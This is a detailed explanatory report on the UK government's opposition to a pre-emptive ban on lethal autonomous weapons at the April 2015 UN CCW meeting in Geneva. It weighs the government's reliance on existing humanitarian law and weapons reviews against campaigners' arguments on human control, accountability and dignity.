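# The UK's opposition to a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, April 2015

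## What the UK said at the Geneva meeting of April 2015

On 13 April 2015, delegates from about 90 countries began a week of talks at the United Nations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted the talks to lead to a pre-emptive ban, meaning a treaty that prohibits a weapon before anyone uses it. The British Foreign Office told the Guardian that it saw no need for a ban because the law of armed conflict already covered the matter, and that the UK was not developing such weapons. The Guardian published Owen Bowcott's report that day under the headline "UK opposes international ban on developing 'killer robots'".

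During the week, the UK said whether it was building lethal autonomous weapons, whether it wanted a ban on them, and whether it would accept any new international rules. These are separate questions, but reports of the UK's position often failed to distinguish between them.

### The treaty, the law and the weapons

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an umbrella treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. Five separate protocols contain its bans and restrictions, and member states can negotiate more, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). One protocol, agreed in 1995, pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, and campaigners took it as their precedent. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

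Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, anyone who plans or carries out an attack has three main duties. They must distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution).

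Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own check, called a weapons review, without international oversight. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, could name only ten countries with a review procedure in place, including the UK. A British campaign group took its name from the article, and this report calls it "the group Article 36".

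States had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2015, and Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows how widely the US and British definitions differed. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive covered any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself after activation, even if a supervisor can override it. A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note used a much narrower definition, under which an autonomous system would "in effect be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a human does. It classed a machine that only follows rules, however elaborate, as "automated". The narrower the definition, the less a government gives up by promising not to build autonomous weapons. According to Boulanin, neither country presented its national definition to the expert meetings, so delegates who heard British assurances about LAWS could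 not be sure which weapons the term covered.

Some weapons already in service fire without a new human decision. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets, and the American Phalanx is a gun that defends ships at close range. Phalanx already counts as an autonomous weapon on some definitions, including the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC). Boulanin notes that such systems have raised little concern because armed forces mostly use them in simple or predictable surroundings, for defence, or against objects. Delegates worried about weapons that could go on the offensive in complex, changing environments, where they would have to tell fighters from bystanders.

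The group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the principle that people must have real control over each individual attack. It became the most widely shared term of the week. *Report on Activities* (2015), by the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, lists eighteen states that took an interest in the phrase in the opening debate. The UK is not among them. France found the phrase "too vague", and the US preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

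### What the meeting could decide

The informal meeting of 13 to 17 April was the CCW's second on the subject. Its mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area for up to five days. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired it and was to report to the CCW's annual meeting under his own responsibility. Thirty invited speakers opened the sessions, which covered technology, law, and then ethics and security. States then asked questions or read statements. Wareham counted 90 countries: 76 parties to the treaty, one signatory and 13 non-signatories. Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) gives 88.

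The delegates had no power to adopt a treaty, and they did not adopt Biontino's report, which went forward as his personal account. UNODA records that CCW members allowed the third meeting, in April 2016, to agree recommendations by consensus; the 2015 mandate had no such provision. The UK therefore stated a position but did not vote down or veto a ban. An early statement like this still carries some weight in a body that works by consensus. When Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, assessed the prospects for a protocol a week later, he named the UK as a country openly opposed to a ban.

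### The Foreign Office statement

Hooton's *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN* (2015), published in the Independent on 14 April, quotes the Foreign Office's statement to the Guardian, which opens: "At present, we do not see the need for a prohibition". The words "At present" left the government free to change its mind. The statement referred to a prohibition on the "use" of LAWS, whereas the Campaign also wanted to outlaw their development and production. The narrower wording probably matters little, given how the delegation spoke about new rules of any kind by the end of the week.

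The UK's reason was that IHL "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". The policy Bowcott reported was by then nearly two years old, if not older. When states first debated these weapons, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, the UK called the existing rules sufficient and declined to support a ban, according to the group Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013).

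The spokesperson also said that the UK "is not developing lethal autonomous weapons systems" and that the operation of its weapons "will always be under human oversight and control". The first assurance covers only the present. A government letter of 1 May 2015, quoted in the group Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), went slightly further and said that the UK "has no plans to develop LAWS". Both are statements of policy that a later government could drop without breaking a treaty.

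The second assurance does not specify how much control humans would have, or when they would exercise it. Lord Astor of Hever had been more specific in an earlier parliamentary answer for the government. He said that in UK operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons, and that a human also acquires the target in all but "a very small number of instances". The answer appears in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, by the group Article 36.

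To show good faith, the Foreign Office added that Britain was concentrating its development work on "remotely piloted systems rather than highly automated systems". The statement described Britain's main focus and did not rule out work on automation.

### What the delegation told the meeting

Wareham gives the fullest account of the delegation's own words. She was campaigning for the ban that the UK opposed and worked partly from colleagues' notes, so her paraphrases call for some care. But she also used statements that delegations had posted online, and she quotes the UK at length. Reaching Critical Will, another member of the Campaign, maintains an archive, *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, which lists UK statements for 13, 15 and 17 April. The evidence for 14 April is Wareham's report.

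- 13 April, opening debate: the UK, along with Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the US, pointed to weapons reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons.
- 13 April, first technical session: it asked what to do when every available choice is bad and the worst is to take no decision at all.
- 14 April, second technical session: it asked whether LAWS might encourage arms races and destabilise relations between states, and proposed transparency about their development, the doctrine for using them and the review process.
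- 14 April, session on characteristics: it said that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist", listed ten questions that its targeting staff work through to validate a target, and declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them".
- 15 April, session on law: it called IHL the applicable framework for all weapons, saw "no reason to believe" that IHL could not deal with "an evolution in automation", and described its weapons reviews and chain of command responsibility.
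- 17 April, session on the way ahead: it welcomed discussion of how states review new weapons, said it was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines or legislation, and supported another informal meeting. It did not endorse a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's formal working group.

Wareham records no British intervention on 16 April, the day for human rights, ethics and international security.

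On 14 April the delegation said that a limited number of British defensive systems could operate in an automatic mode, and that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" of that mode. This qualifies the promise of human control, because setting the limits within which a machine may fire gives a person less control than approving each shot. That may be adequate for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, but it is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of Lord Astor's answer that a human authorises every release. Unless the parameters are very tight, it also falls short of control over each individual attack.

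The UK's transparency proposal of 14 April was compatible with its scepticism of 17 April. The UK was willing to discuss how states apply existing law and to have them disclose more about it, but it was not persuaded that they needed further rules. Its mention of "guidelines" extended that doubt to non-binding texts.

### Where other states stood

Only seven of the about 90 countries at the meeting declared support for a ban. Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See repeated their support, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine backed a ban for the first time. Egypt, an earlier supporter, was absent. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka were among those that wanted to keep the option open. Arms Control Today found widespread agreement that states should control such weapons, but no consensus on how to do it. The UK was therefore in the majority in not backing a ban, but it was more unusual in arguing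 openly that a ban was unnecessary.

No state told the meeting that it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Only the US and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring them. The UK, France, Canada and Japan each said that they had no plans ever to acquire them, but none of the four supported a ban. Human Rights Watch (2015), a co-founder of the Campaign, told an event on the last day that it was pleased to hear this from the UK and France, then "immediately disappointed" when they insisted that any new law was unnecessary. *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* (2015), by the group Article 36, describes the same division, so the campaigners criticised the UK but did not accuse it of declaring an interest in the weapons.

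The UK was more reluctant than the US to support new rules, even though it said it did not intend to have LAWS and the US would not rule out acquiring them. The US proposed that CCW members agree in November on a document setting out a review process for all weapons, perhaps as a list of best practices or a political declaration. The UK doubted that more guidelines would help.

The choice between an informal meeting and a GGE mattered because the Campaign hoped a GGE would lead to a negotiating mandate at the CCW's review conference in late 2016. At least a dozen states supported a GGE, including Germany, which wanted it to work on transparency measures. The US was flexible and India was cautious. France and the UK did not say they would back a GGE. In November the members agreed on a third informal meeting, the format the UK had supported.

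### The newspaper reports

Nothing on record from that week supports Hooton's headline in the Independent, which said the UK government backed the "international development" of killer robots. His first sentence says only that the UK was opposing a ban, and a few lines later he reports the Foreign Office's denial that it was developing such weapons. Opposing a ban does leave other countries free to develop the weapons, and a critic can fairly object to that, but it falls short of supporting their development. Israel came closer to that position than the UK did. In the opening debate, it was the only state to suggest that the weapons might bring benefits, and it asked states to keep "an open mind".

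The Guardian's headline is more accurate. It refers to a ban on "developing" the weapons, whereas the Foreign Office had spoken of their "use", but the ban discussed in Geneva covered both, and the UK supported neither part.

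## The UK government's case that existing law was enough

The Foreign Office told the Guardian that IHL already regulated these weapons sufficiently, but gave little of its reasoning. Alistair Burt, then a Foreign Office minister, had set out much more of it in the House of Commons on 17 June 2013, in a debate that Parallel Parliament (2013) carries in full. Together with what the delegation said in Geneva in April 2015, Burt's speech yields an argument in five steps:

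1. IHL applies to every weapon used in armed conflict, including weapons that its drafters never imagined. Burt said it "was designed to withstand future changes in technology".
2. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must check, in a weapons review, whether it could use that weapon lawfully.
3. If nobody could use the weapon in line with distinction, proportionality and precaution, it fails the check. It is already unlawful, even though no treaty names it.
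4. A special ban would therefore prohibit only what the law already forbids.
5. A ban might also block lawful and useful technology. Burt said it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities".

Welsh reported universal agreement in Geneva on the first step, that the three duties apply to LAWS. The third and fourth steps are weaker, and they depend on what a weapons review can do.

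### How a British weapons review works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), published eleven months after the Geneva meeting, describes how the ministry reviews weapons. Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force conduct the reviews at the ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham. The centre is outside the chain of command of any single service.

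Lawyers normally review a project at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the equipment enters service. One lawyer follows the project and receives the results of tests and trials, including live firing or computer modelling. That lawyer sends draft advice to the procurement team, which checks that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer must also approve and sign the final advice. When troops need something urgently, the first advice can be oral, and a fuller written version follows.

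The legal reviews cover sights, data links and the software that processes target data, as well as bombs and guns. Any change in a system's use or capability requires a new review, so a software update that let an existing drone choose its own targets would need one.

However, British lawyers reviewing a weapon can also approve it with limits on how the armed forces may use it. They might clear an autonomous weapon for the open sea but rule it out for towns. So the third step of the government's argument holds only for a weapon that nobody could use lawfully anywhere. For any other weapon, existing law restricts some uses and permits the rest, which is less than campaigners wanted from a ban.

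The ministry also reviews equipment that another country has already reviewed, because states interpret even the same legal obligation differently. This is sensible practice, but those differences mean another government's lawyers could approve a weapon that British lawyers would reject. The group Article 36 (2016) cited this risk when it argued against relying on national reviews.

### Who answers for an attack

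Under the law of war, commanders are responsible for unlawful attacks they order and for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented. The UK held that these rules would continue to work because a person would always be in charge. Burt called human control "an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability.

The Ministry of Defence made a related point when an MP asked what stops a sensor-fused munition, which finds its target with its own sensors, from mistaking a civilian target for a military one. In the answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the ministry said that "the targeting process, not the weapon" takes account of discrimination, proportionality and precautions. People run that process under a targeting directive for the theatre of operations and under rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. On this account, the weapon has no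 legal duties. Reviewing lawyers decide the conditions in which the armed forces may use it, and commanders are responsible for keeping to those conditions.

Weapons that fire without a new human decision each time are the difficult case. Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked Burt how a naval weapon that works entirely automatically once someone has set its parameters differs from a fully autonomous one. Burt replied that setting the parameters "is the human element". He said a ship's defences against missiles do not need an operator "to press the button each second", and that lethal autonomous robots would be "a step beyond that".

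But earlier in the debate Burt had agreed that the lack of human intervention after activation defines such robots. A ship's gun in automatic mode fits that description. If a weapon falls outside the category because humans set its parameters, it is hard to say what would remain in it, since someone would have to set limits for almost any weapon an armed force would want to use.

### The ten target-validation questions

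On 14 April 2015 the UK delegation argued that a machine could not do the job of its targeting staff. It gave a non-exhaustive list of ten questions that the staff work through, more than once if necessary. It described this process as "fundamentally based upon human judgment" and said a robotic system would need programming "beyond current technology and beyond even that envisaged for the future" to answer the questions.

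Wareham does not reproduce the ten questions, but IHL itself determines much of what they would have to settle. Suppose that a drone's camera picks out a lorry beside a market, and that the lorry may be carrying rockets. Before an attack, someone has to answer questions such as these:

- Is the lorry really a military target?
- How many civilians would an explosion probably kill or injure?
- Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the rockets?
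- Could the attack wait until the lorry has left, or would a smaller weapon do?

Image recognition might help identify the lorry and count the people near it. The third question is harder to program a machine to answer, because the answer depends on what the rockets would otherwise do and what the commander is trying to achieve. Two conscientious officers could disagree, and both would have to reassess if a bus then pulled up beside the lorry.

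Now suppose the lorry is on an empty desert road, and the staff send a weapon to destroy any rocket launcher it finds on a ten-kilometre stretch in the next half-hour. They have answered most of the questions in advance, so the machine only has to recognise a launcher. The UK's argument does not rule out this weapon, even though it selects and attacks its target without further human action. The argument applies to a machine that does all the work of the targeting staff, which is close to the very demanding definition of autonomy in the ministry's 2011 doctrine note. It applies much less to simpler weapons that might be built sooner.

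The UK delegation also made its forecast about the technology with great confidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the same meeting that machines could already recognise faces and gaits at a "superhuman" level, according to Welsh, but he did not say that they could tell combatants from civilians. Scepticism about the technology did not have to lead to the UK's policy. Germany shared the UK's doubts and said that the capability to comply with IHL "will not be possible", but it was ready to work on a new transparency instrument.

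### What the UK said in 2013

The UK had already opposed a ban at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013, arguing that existing rules were enough. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had asked each state to declare a moratorium on the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until states agreed on rules. According to UN Geneva (2013), several delegations wanted a ban before the weapons became too difficult to restrict, while others thought the question belonged in a disarmament forum.

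Nia Griffith, the Labour MP who called the Commons debate in June, said the UK had been the only state to oppose a moratorium. Burt countered that many states had expressed no view and that French and American attitudes were "very similar to our own".

Burt went further on the law than the UK had gone in Geneva. When Griffith argued that robots "may never be able to meet" the requirements of IHL, he answered, "She is absolutely correct; they will not." He said this was why the UK was not developing them and why existing law should prevent anyone from doing so. When the Liberal Democrat MP Tessa Munt asked what would stop British companies from building them for export, he gave the same answer and added that such weapons would not fit the export criteria.

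Burt said that the UK had "no plans at present" to develop lethal autonomous weapons but would not turn that policy into a formal moratorium. He said that British policy was in some areas stricter than the law required. He argued that nobody could predict how the technology would develop, so the UK must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within international law.

*Parliamentary debate*, from the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), says that "no plans at present" appears to be at odds with the claim that the weapons will never comply. The group Article 36 pointed to another inconsistency. Burt had said both that existing law would prevent the development of these weapons and that it was robust enough to "regulate" their development and use, but these statements agree only if "regulate" means "prohibit".

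Burt may have been reserving the right to use more automation, not full autonomy. That would remove much of the contradiction, but it does not explain why he said "no plans at present" about lethal autonomous robots themselves. In a later letter, he also stressed that the UK did not intend to rule out developing such technologies, according to the group Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*.

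### William Boothby's argument

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former RAF lawyer, also argued against a ban at the April 2015 meeting, but he did not speak for the government. The programme kept by Reaching Critical Will lists him among the invited experts on 15 April, under the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and lists the United Kingdom separately among the states that responded.

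Boothby agreed with the government that IHL was sufficient and that states should concentrate on weapons reviews. He rejected both a ban and a moratorium, and he found "meaningful human control" too vague. But his reasons differed from Burt's. Using the example of a soldier clearing a dark house, he argued that no one can rule out a future machine that discriminates better than a person. A soldier in that position may have to decide in an instant, frightened and hardly able to see, so a machine would not need perfect judgement to do better.

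*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a personal view by Wing Commander Jim Beldon in the RAF's Air Power Review in late 2015, took this argument further. Beldon drew on the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who spent nearly two-thirds of a 2010 paper on the ethical failings of people in combat. Beldon thought it might one day be right to let machines make lethal decisions because they would not suffer from fear, fatigue or hatred. Evidence that soldiers commit crimes does not show that a robot would recognise a surrender, and Beldon conceded that Arkin's case relied mainly on human failure and that the virtues of machines were "as yet unproven".

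### Whether both premises can support one policy

Burt's "will not" and Boothby's "cannot rule out" both lead to the conclusion that states need no ban, but they cannot both be true of the same weapon. They also imply very different things about what states would give up under a ban.

If fully autonomous weapons can never comply with IHL, a ban on them would not deprive the UK of any lawful weapon. The only drawbacks would be the effort of negotiating the ban and the risk of drafting it too broadly, but a treaty could bind governments whose lawyers read IHL more permissively. On this premise, the fourth step of the government's argument is plausible, but the fifth is weak.

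If the weapons might one day comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), a ban could do serious harm by keeping armies from using a machine that would have killed fewer civilians. But in that case existing law does not prohibit the weapons permanently, and a ban would add something to it. This strengthens the fifth step of the argument but defeats the fourth. Greece raised the corresponding problem for campaigners on 15 April, when it asked what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if such weapons could fully comply with IHL. China asked the experts who opposed a ban to spell out its disadvantages and said that some of their examples were "not comparable to autonomous weapons".

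The government could have avoided the conflict by claiming that IHL forbids autonomous weapons for as long as nobody can use them lawfully, and permits them if that changes. This is in effect Boothby's position, and it fits the Foreign Office's "at present" and Burt's reservation of rights. It is a coherent reason to oppose a permanent ban, but a weaker one to oppose a moratorium, which states could lift if the technology improved. Ministers would also have had to give up their most reassuring claim, that the law already rules such weapons out.

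The two premises can also be reconciled if they concern different weapons. Full autonomy would never be lawful, but a badly drafted ban on it might also catch lawful automation. The UK's later *Characterization of LAWS* makes a similar point, warning that a focus on definitions "risks drawing arbitrary lines". Concern about an overly broad ban was reasonable in 2015, when there was no agreed definition, but it is an argument for careful drafting and does not show that states should refuse to negotiate.

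It is unclear which premise the government held by April 2015. Beldon understood the official view to be that a fully autonomous system could never meet the law's requirements. Welsh reported that the UK thought programming might one day count as an acceptable form of human control and might even reduce civilian casualties. His summary is second-hand and fits poorly with the delegation's statement of 14 April, but it is close to Burt's view that setting the parameters is the human element. According to UNA-UK, the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, agreed in a reply to campaigners after the meeting that the government needed to "reflect on how best UK policy can be further developed and articulated".

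## The campaigners' case for a ban and their criticism of the UK

British campaigners put their requests to the government before the Geneva meeting opened, at a roundtable in London on 25 March 2015. The UK delegation, parliamentarians, the group Article 36 and UNA-UK took part. Article 36 provides the secretariat for the all-party parliamentary group that hosted the roundtable, so the published account comes from the campaigners' side. According to Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems* (2015), everyone present broadly agreed that weapons need meaningful human control, and that this includes an operator who knows the law and the context and deliberates before acting. When the UK delegation asked for a definition, others replied that states would get further by endorsing the principle first.

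On 8 April five organisations wrote to Philip Hammond, the Foreign Secretary: the Acronym Institute for Disarmament Diplomacy, Action on Armed Violence, Article 36, UNA-UK and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists, lawyers and other specialists. They asked the UK to explain in Geneva how it handled weapons with automatic and autonomous functions, to publicly support "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and to gather its scattered statements into one national policy.

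Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015), a statement published with the letter, urged the government to help write the principle into new international law. The letter does not ask for a ban or a treaty. The UK had given an assurance in March 2013 that its weapons "will always remain under human control", and the campaigners argued that if the government meant this, it had an interest in binding everyone else to it. On the opening morning in Geneva, the UK called for an agreed definition of LAWS but did not endorse the principle, and UNA-UK (2015) complained about this the same day.

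### Nash's criticism and the two-thirds figure

Thomas Nash, the director of the group Article 36, told the Guardian that the British position "will have to change". He said that automatic target recognition, in which software picks out likely targets from sensor data, was already making it unclear who decides on an attack. Article 36 had made a similar point in 2013, saying that some weapons in service already made "the final choice of target". The criticism concerns the British promise of human control. An operator who approves a target proposed by software is formally in charge, but may have only seconds to judge it and little information besides what the software supplies.

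Campaigners also said that most governments agreed with them about human control. Human Rights Watch told the meeting on 13 April that "nearly two-thirds" of that morning's government statements had cited the need for meaningful human control. The Campaign's own report supports a weaker claim. In it, Wareham says that two-thirds of the 32 states that spoke referred to "meaningful or effective or adequate" control, but only 18 expressed interest in "meaningful human control". (Her footnote names 19 because it includes Greece, which is missing from her list of speakers.) Expressing that interest did not mean supporting a ban, which only three states urged in the opening debate.

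Human Rights Watch saw no real distinction between requiring human control and imposing a ban, arguing that "if you require meaningful human control, you are banning fully autonomous weapons". This follows from the Campaign's definition of such weapons as those without meaningful human control. But governments could accept the phrase and still disagree about how much control it required. Poland called it a useful framework "without any prejudice to the final result".

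### What national reviews leave out

Campaigners thought the weapons reviews that the UK preferred to a treaty were a weak system. In remarks published in the group Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), Nash told the session on law that few states met their duty to review weapons, that states disclosed little, and that nobody had settled how reviewers should assess the human control a weapon needs to be lawful.

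A year later the group Article 36 gave delegates a fuller version in a briefing paper. It said that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, which is still more than the ten that Boulanin could name. Only some reviewers consider human rights law. The teams are small and consist mostly of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to assess complex software. Only a state considering an autonomous weapon would review it, and the countries it might be used against would have no say. The group also found little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon, but this point is weaker because secrecy would also hide any rejections.

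The UK Ministry of Defence answered the charge of secrecy in March 2016. It said national security will always limit openness about weapons reviews because they deal with classified material on how weapons perform. It published its review procedure, and in autumn 2015 it had held what it called the first international forum on weapons reviews, where fourteen states compared their methods. It also invited the ICRC and selected non-governmental organisations to contribute. These steps made the procedure more open, but not the results of the reviews.

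A defender of reviews could add that a government that ignores its existing duty to review weapons might well ignore a ban, or never sign one. Campaigners had a better case on standards. If international law contains no agreed rule on human control, more diligent reviews will not create one, and the ministry itself accepted that states interpret the same obligations differently. A treaty would give every reviewer the same test, so a government could support both a treaty and reviews. China asked the experts who opposed a ban why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the duty to review weapons already existed.

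### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Days before the meeting, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues that a fully autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully without anyone being legally responsible.

Such a weapon might fire on surrendering soldiers without anyone having instructed it to. A war crime requires a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. The machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit the crime, and a court could not meaningfully punish it. The commander who deployed it would be directly responsible only if he or she had meant it to be used for a crime.

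That leaves command responsibility for the crimes of subordinates, which applies only if the superior knew or should have known of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

- The machine has committed no crime in law, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.
- The commander may have had no warning. It is unclear whether one robot's mistake would put commanders on notice about every robot running the same software.
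- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander may have lost effective control, for instance because communications failed.

A court can at least try a human soldier who commits a crime without warning, but if an autonomous weapon did the same thing, there would be no one to try until its commander had reason to expect it to happen again.

Victims could hardly rely on civil courts instead. Human Rights Watch mainly examined American law, under which the government is immune from claims over combat and harm abroad, and government contractors share much of that protection. This immunity prevented relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down, from suing the US. In Britain the Supreme Court had let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue, but it kept the Ministry of Defence immune for high-level policy and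 for decisions "made in the heat of battle". A no-fault fund could pay victims, but it would not establish that anyone had done wrong.

The UK replied that a person in its chain of command would always be in charge. Israel gave a fuller reply on 15 April, saying that autonomous weapons would not really make decisions but would "operate as designed and programmed by humans", and that those who develop and use them must ensure that they comply with IHL. On this view the weapon is a tool, and its users remain responsible. Human Rights Watch had already argued against this comparison, saying that an operator who could not foresee the attack would still escape conviction.

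Part of this accountability gap already exists, because conventional missiles also go astray and kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. Human Rights Watch also concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, as distinct from any individual. Autonomy adds to the gap because there might no longer be a person who chose the target and could stand trial for that choice. The problem grows with the weapon's freedom to operate, from small for one confined to half an hour over an empty road to large for one that roams a city. States could narrow the gap without a ban by making reckless deployment a crime, but this would still require new law.

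### Human dignity

The objection from dignity would keep its force even if engineers built a machine that obeyed IHL perfectly, while most of the legal arguments would not. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so letting it decide to kill fails to respect the victim as a person, even if the victim is a lawful target. ICRAC (2015) said that delegating violence to a machine, "whether lethal or less lethal", violates human dignity.

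Campaigners tied this to the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of IHL under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. Greece was uneasy about machines taking life-and-death decisions, and said the clause was the only legal principle it could think of as a basis for a prohibition. But it said "We have our doubts" about whether so general a principle could support new binding rules.

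Canada challenged the moral argument by asking "what about the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by such weapons. The US accepted that dignity mattered but warned against confusing legal questions with ethical ones, and it suggested that LAWS might help in peacekeeping or deter human rights abuses. Campaigners also feared that LAWS would be used for policing, borders and crowd control. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) says that human rights law and national law would play a vital role in decisions about these uses.

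Canada's question is hard to dismiss if the machines would save lives, though nobody had shown that they would. A gunner who shells a map reference does not weigh the worth of each person there either, so campaigners need to explain why it is worse when a machine fails to do so. The argument also applies mainly to weapons that attack people and hardly at all to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, so on its own it supports a narrower ban than the Campaign wanted. The UK's case still did not answer the argument, because a weapons review establishes whether a weapon is lawful, and the objection is that lawfulness is not enough.

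### Acting before the weapons exist

Some experts in Geneva recommended a "legal pause", in which states would make no new rules while the technology developed. Nash replied that allowing development was itself a decision. In his organisation's experience, governments that already owned a weapon tended to argue that it must be legal because no treaty prohibited it.

Human Rights Watch expected armed forces to use autonomous weapons in populated areas even if a rule confined them to safe places, as had happened with cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions had argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, but even generally responsible armed forces used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch also feared that repressive governments would override the limits.

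Many states banned cluster munitions in 2008, after decades of use, so weapons can still be prohibited after they are deployed, but by then they have done much of their harm. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, however, cautioned delegates against "blanket determinations" about future machines based on current technology. Waiting has an advantage if the technology might turn out to protect civilians. The size of that advantage depends on whether governments would give up the weapons if they failed to protect civilians, and the history of cluster munitions is not encouraging.

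Campaigners preferred the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Sri Lanka, due to preside over the CCW's annual meeting in November, also cited it. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists a November 2015 report that presents the laser ban as a model for one on killer robots. In Geneva, Human Rights Watch recalled that military lawyers had called each of the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise.

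The protocol on blinding lasers shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance, by consensus. It is less clear whether autonomy is a similar case. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) points out that autonomous weapons, unlike those the CCW had dealt with before, generally did not yet exist and were hard to picture. Negotiators could describe a blinding laser by the injury it was designed to cause, but autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, and engineers can add it by degrees to a missile, a drone or a gun.

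Campaigners had two answers to this. Human Rights Watch said that negotiators always settle definitions last, because the definition decides what a treaty covers. Nash said that a user has less control over a weapon that searches for longer, covers a wider area, relies on broader indicators of what counts as a target, or operates among more people and objects that match those indicators. States could limit each of these without first agreeing what an autonomous weapon is. His list comes closer to a workable rule than the slogan does, though it looks more like regulation than a simple ban.

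### The Red Cross position in 2015

The ICRC, the traditional guardian of IHL, agreed partly with the campaigners and partly with the UK. It said in its opening statement, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It wanted states to consider the legal and ethical issues before they developed or deployed these weapons further. It also had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in very limited tasks and simple surroundings, and spoke of "deep discomfort" with any weapon that puts force beyond human control.

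The ICRC encouraged every state to conduct weapons reviews, as the UK did, and asked governments to share their reviews of existing weapons as far as they could. But its legal expert Kathleen Lawand told the meeting that there were too many issues to leave to national reviews alone. On the last day, the ICRC said that efforts to promote reviews were "not a substitute" for considering international limits on autonomy. The UK could therefore cite the ICRC to oppose an immediate ban, but not to argue that no new limits were worth discussing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) later went further and urged states to negotiate binding rules.

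### The exchange of letters

Hammond replied to the campaigners on 1 May 2015. He repeated what the delegation had said in Geneva about British plans and the limits of the technology, and accepted that the UK needed to combine its statements into a clearer policy. The UK did not change its position on new law. In November it told CCW members that IHL was "appropriate and sufficient", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015).

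Five organisations wrote again on 6 April 2016, with Drone Wars UK in place of ICRAC. They thanked the government for describing its targeting process in Geneva, which had met part of their first request. They then asked what the promise of human control meant in practice, including how a weapon would remain under control after its release and what the UK counted as a weapon. They again asked for support for meaningful human control, pressed for a treaty, and reminded Hammond that the consolidated policy had not appeared.

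Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, replied in May in a letter that the group Article 36 published in full. He rejected meaningful human control on the grounds that what counts as meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". His objection does not fit easily with the campaigners' account of the roundtable. It would also apply to the proportionality rule, which requires a judgement about what harm is excessive and which the UK considered workable.

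Ellwood gave three reasons against a treaty. He said existing law was sufficient, and a new treaty might weaken it by implying that it was not. He said autonomous technology might bring benefits, such as more precise weapons, better disaster relief and better logistics. He also said it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define", when states did not even agree whether a prohibition would cover automated weapons already in service. The problem of definition was real. The argument about benefits was weaker, because a ban on weapons need not affect disaster relief or logistics, though it might prevent the development of more precise weapons.

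The government answered no to the questions about meaningful human control and a treaty, and gave reasons for both answers. It did not explain how a weapon stays under control after release, beyond calling the relationship between operator and machine an "intelligent partnership". It also did not say what it counted as a weapon, and Ellwood did not mention the consolidated policy.

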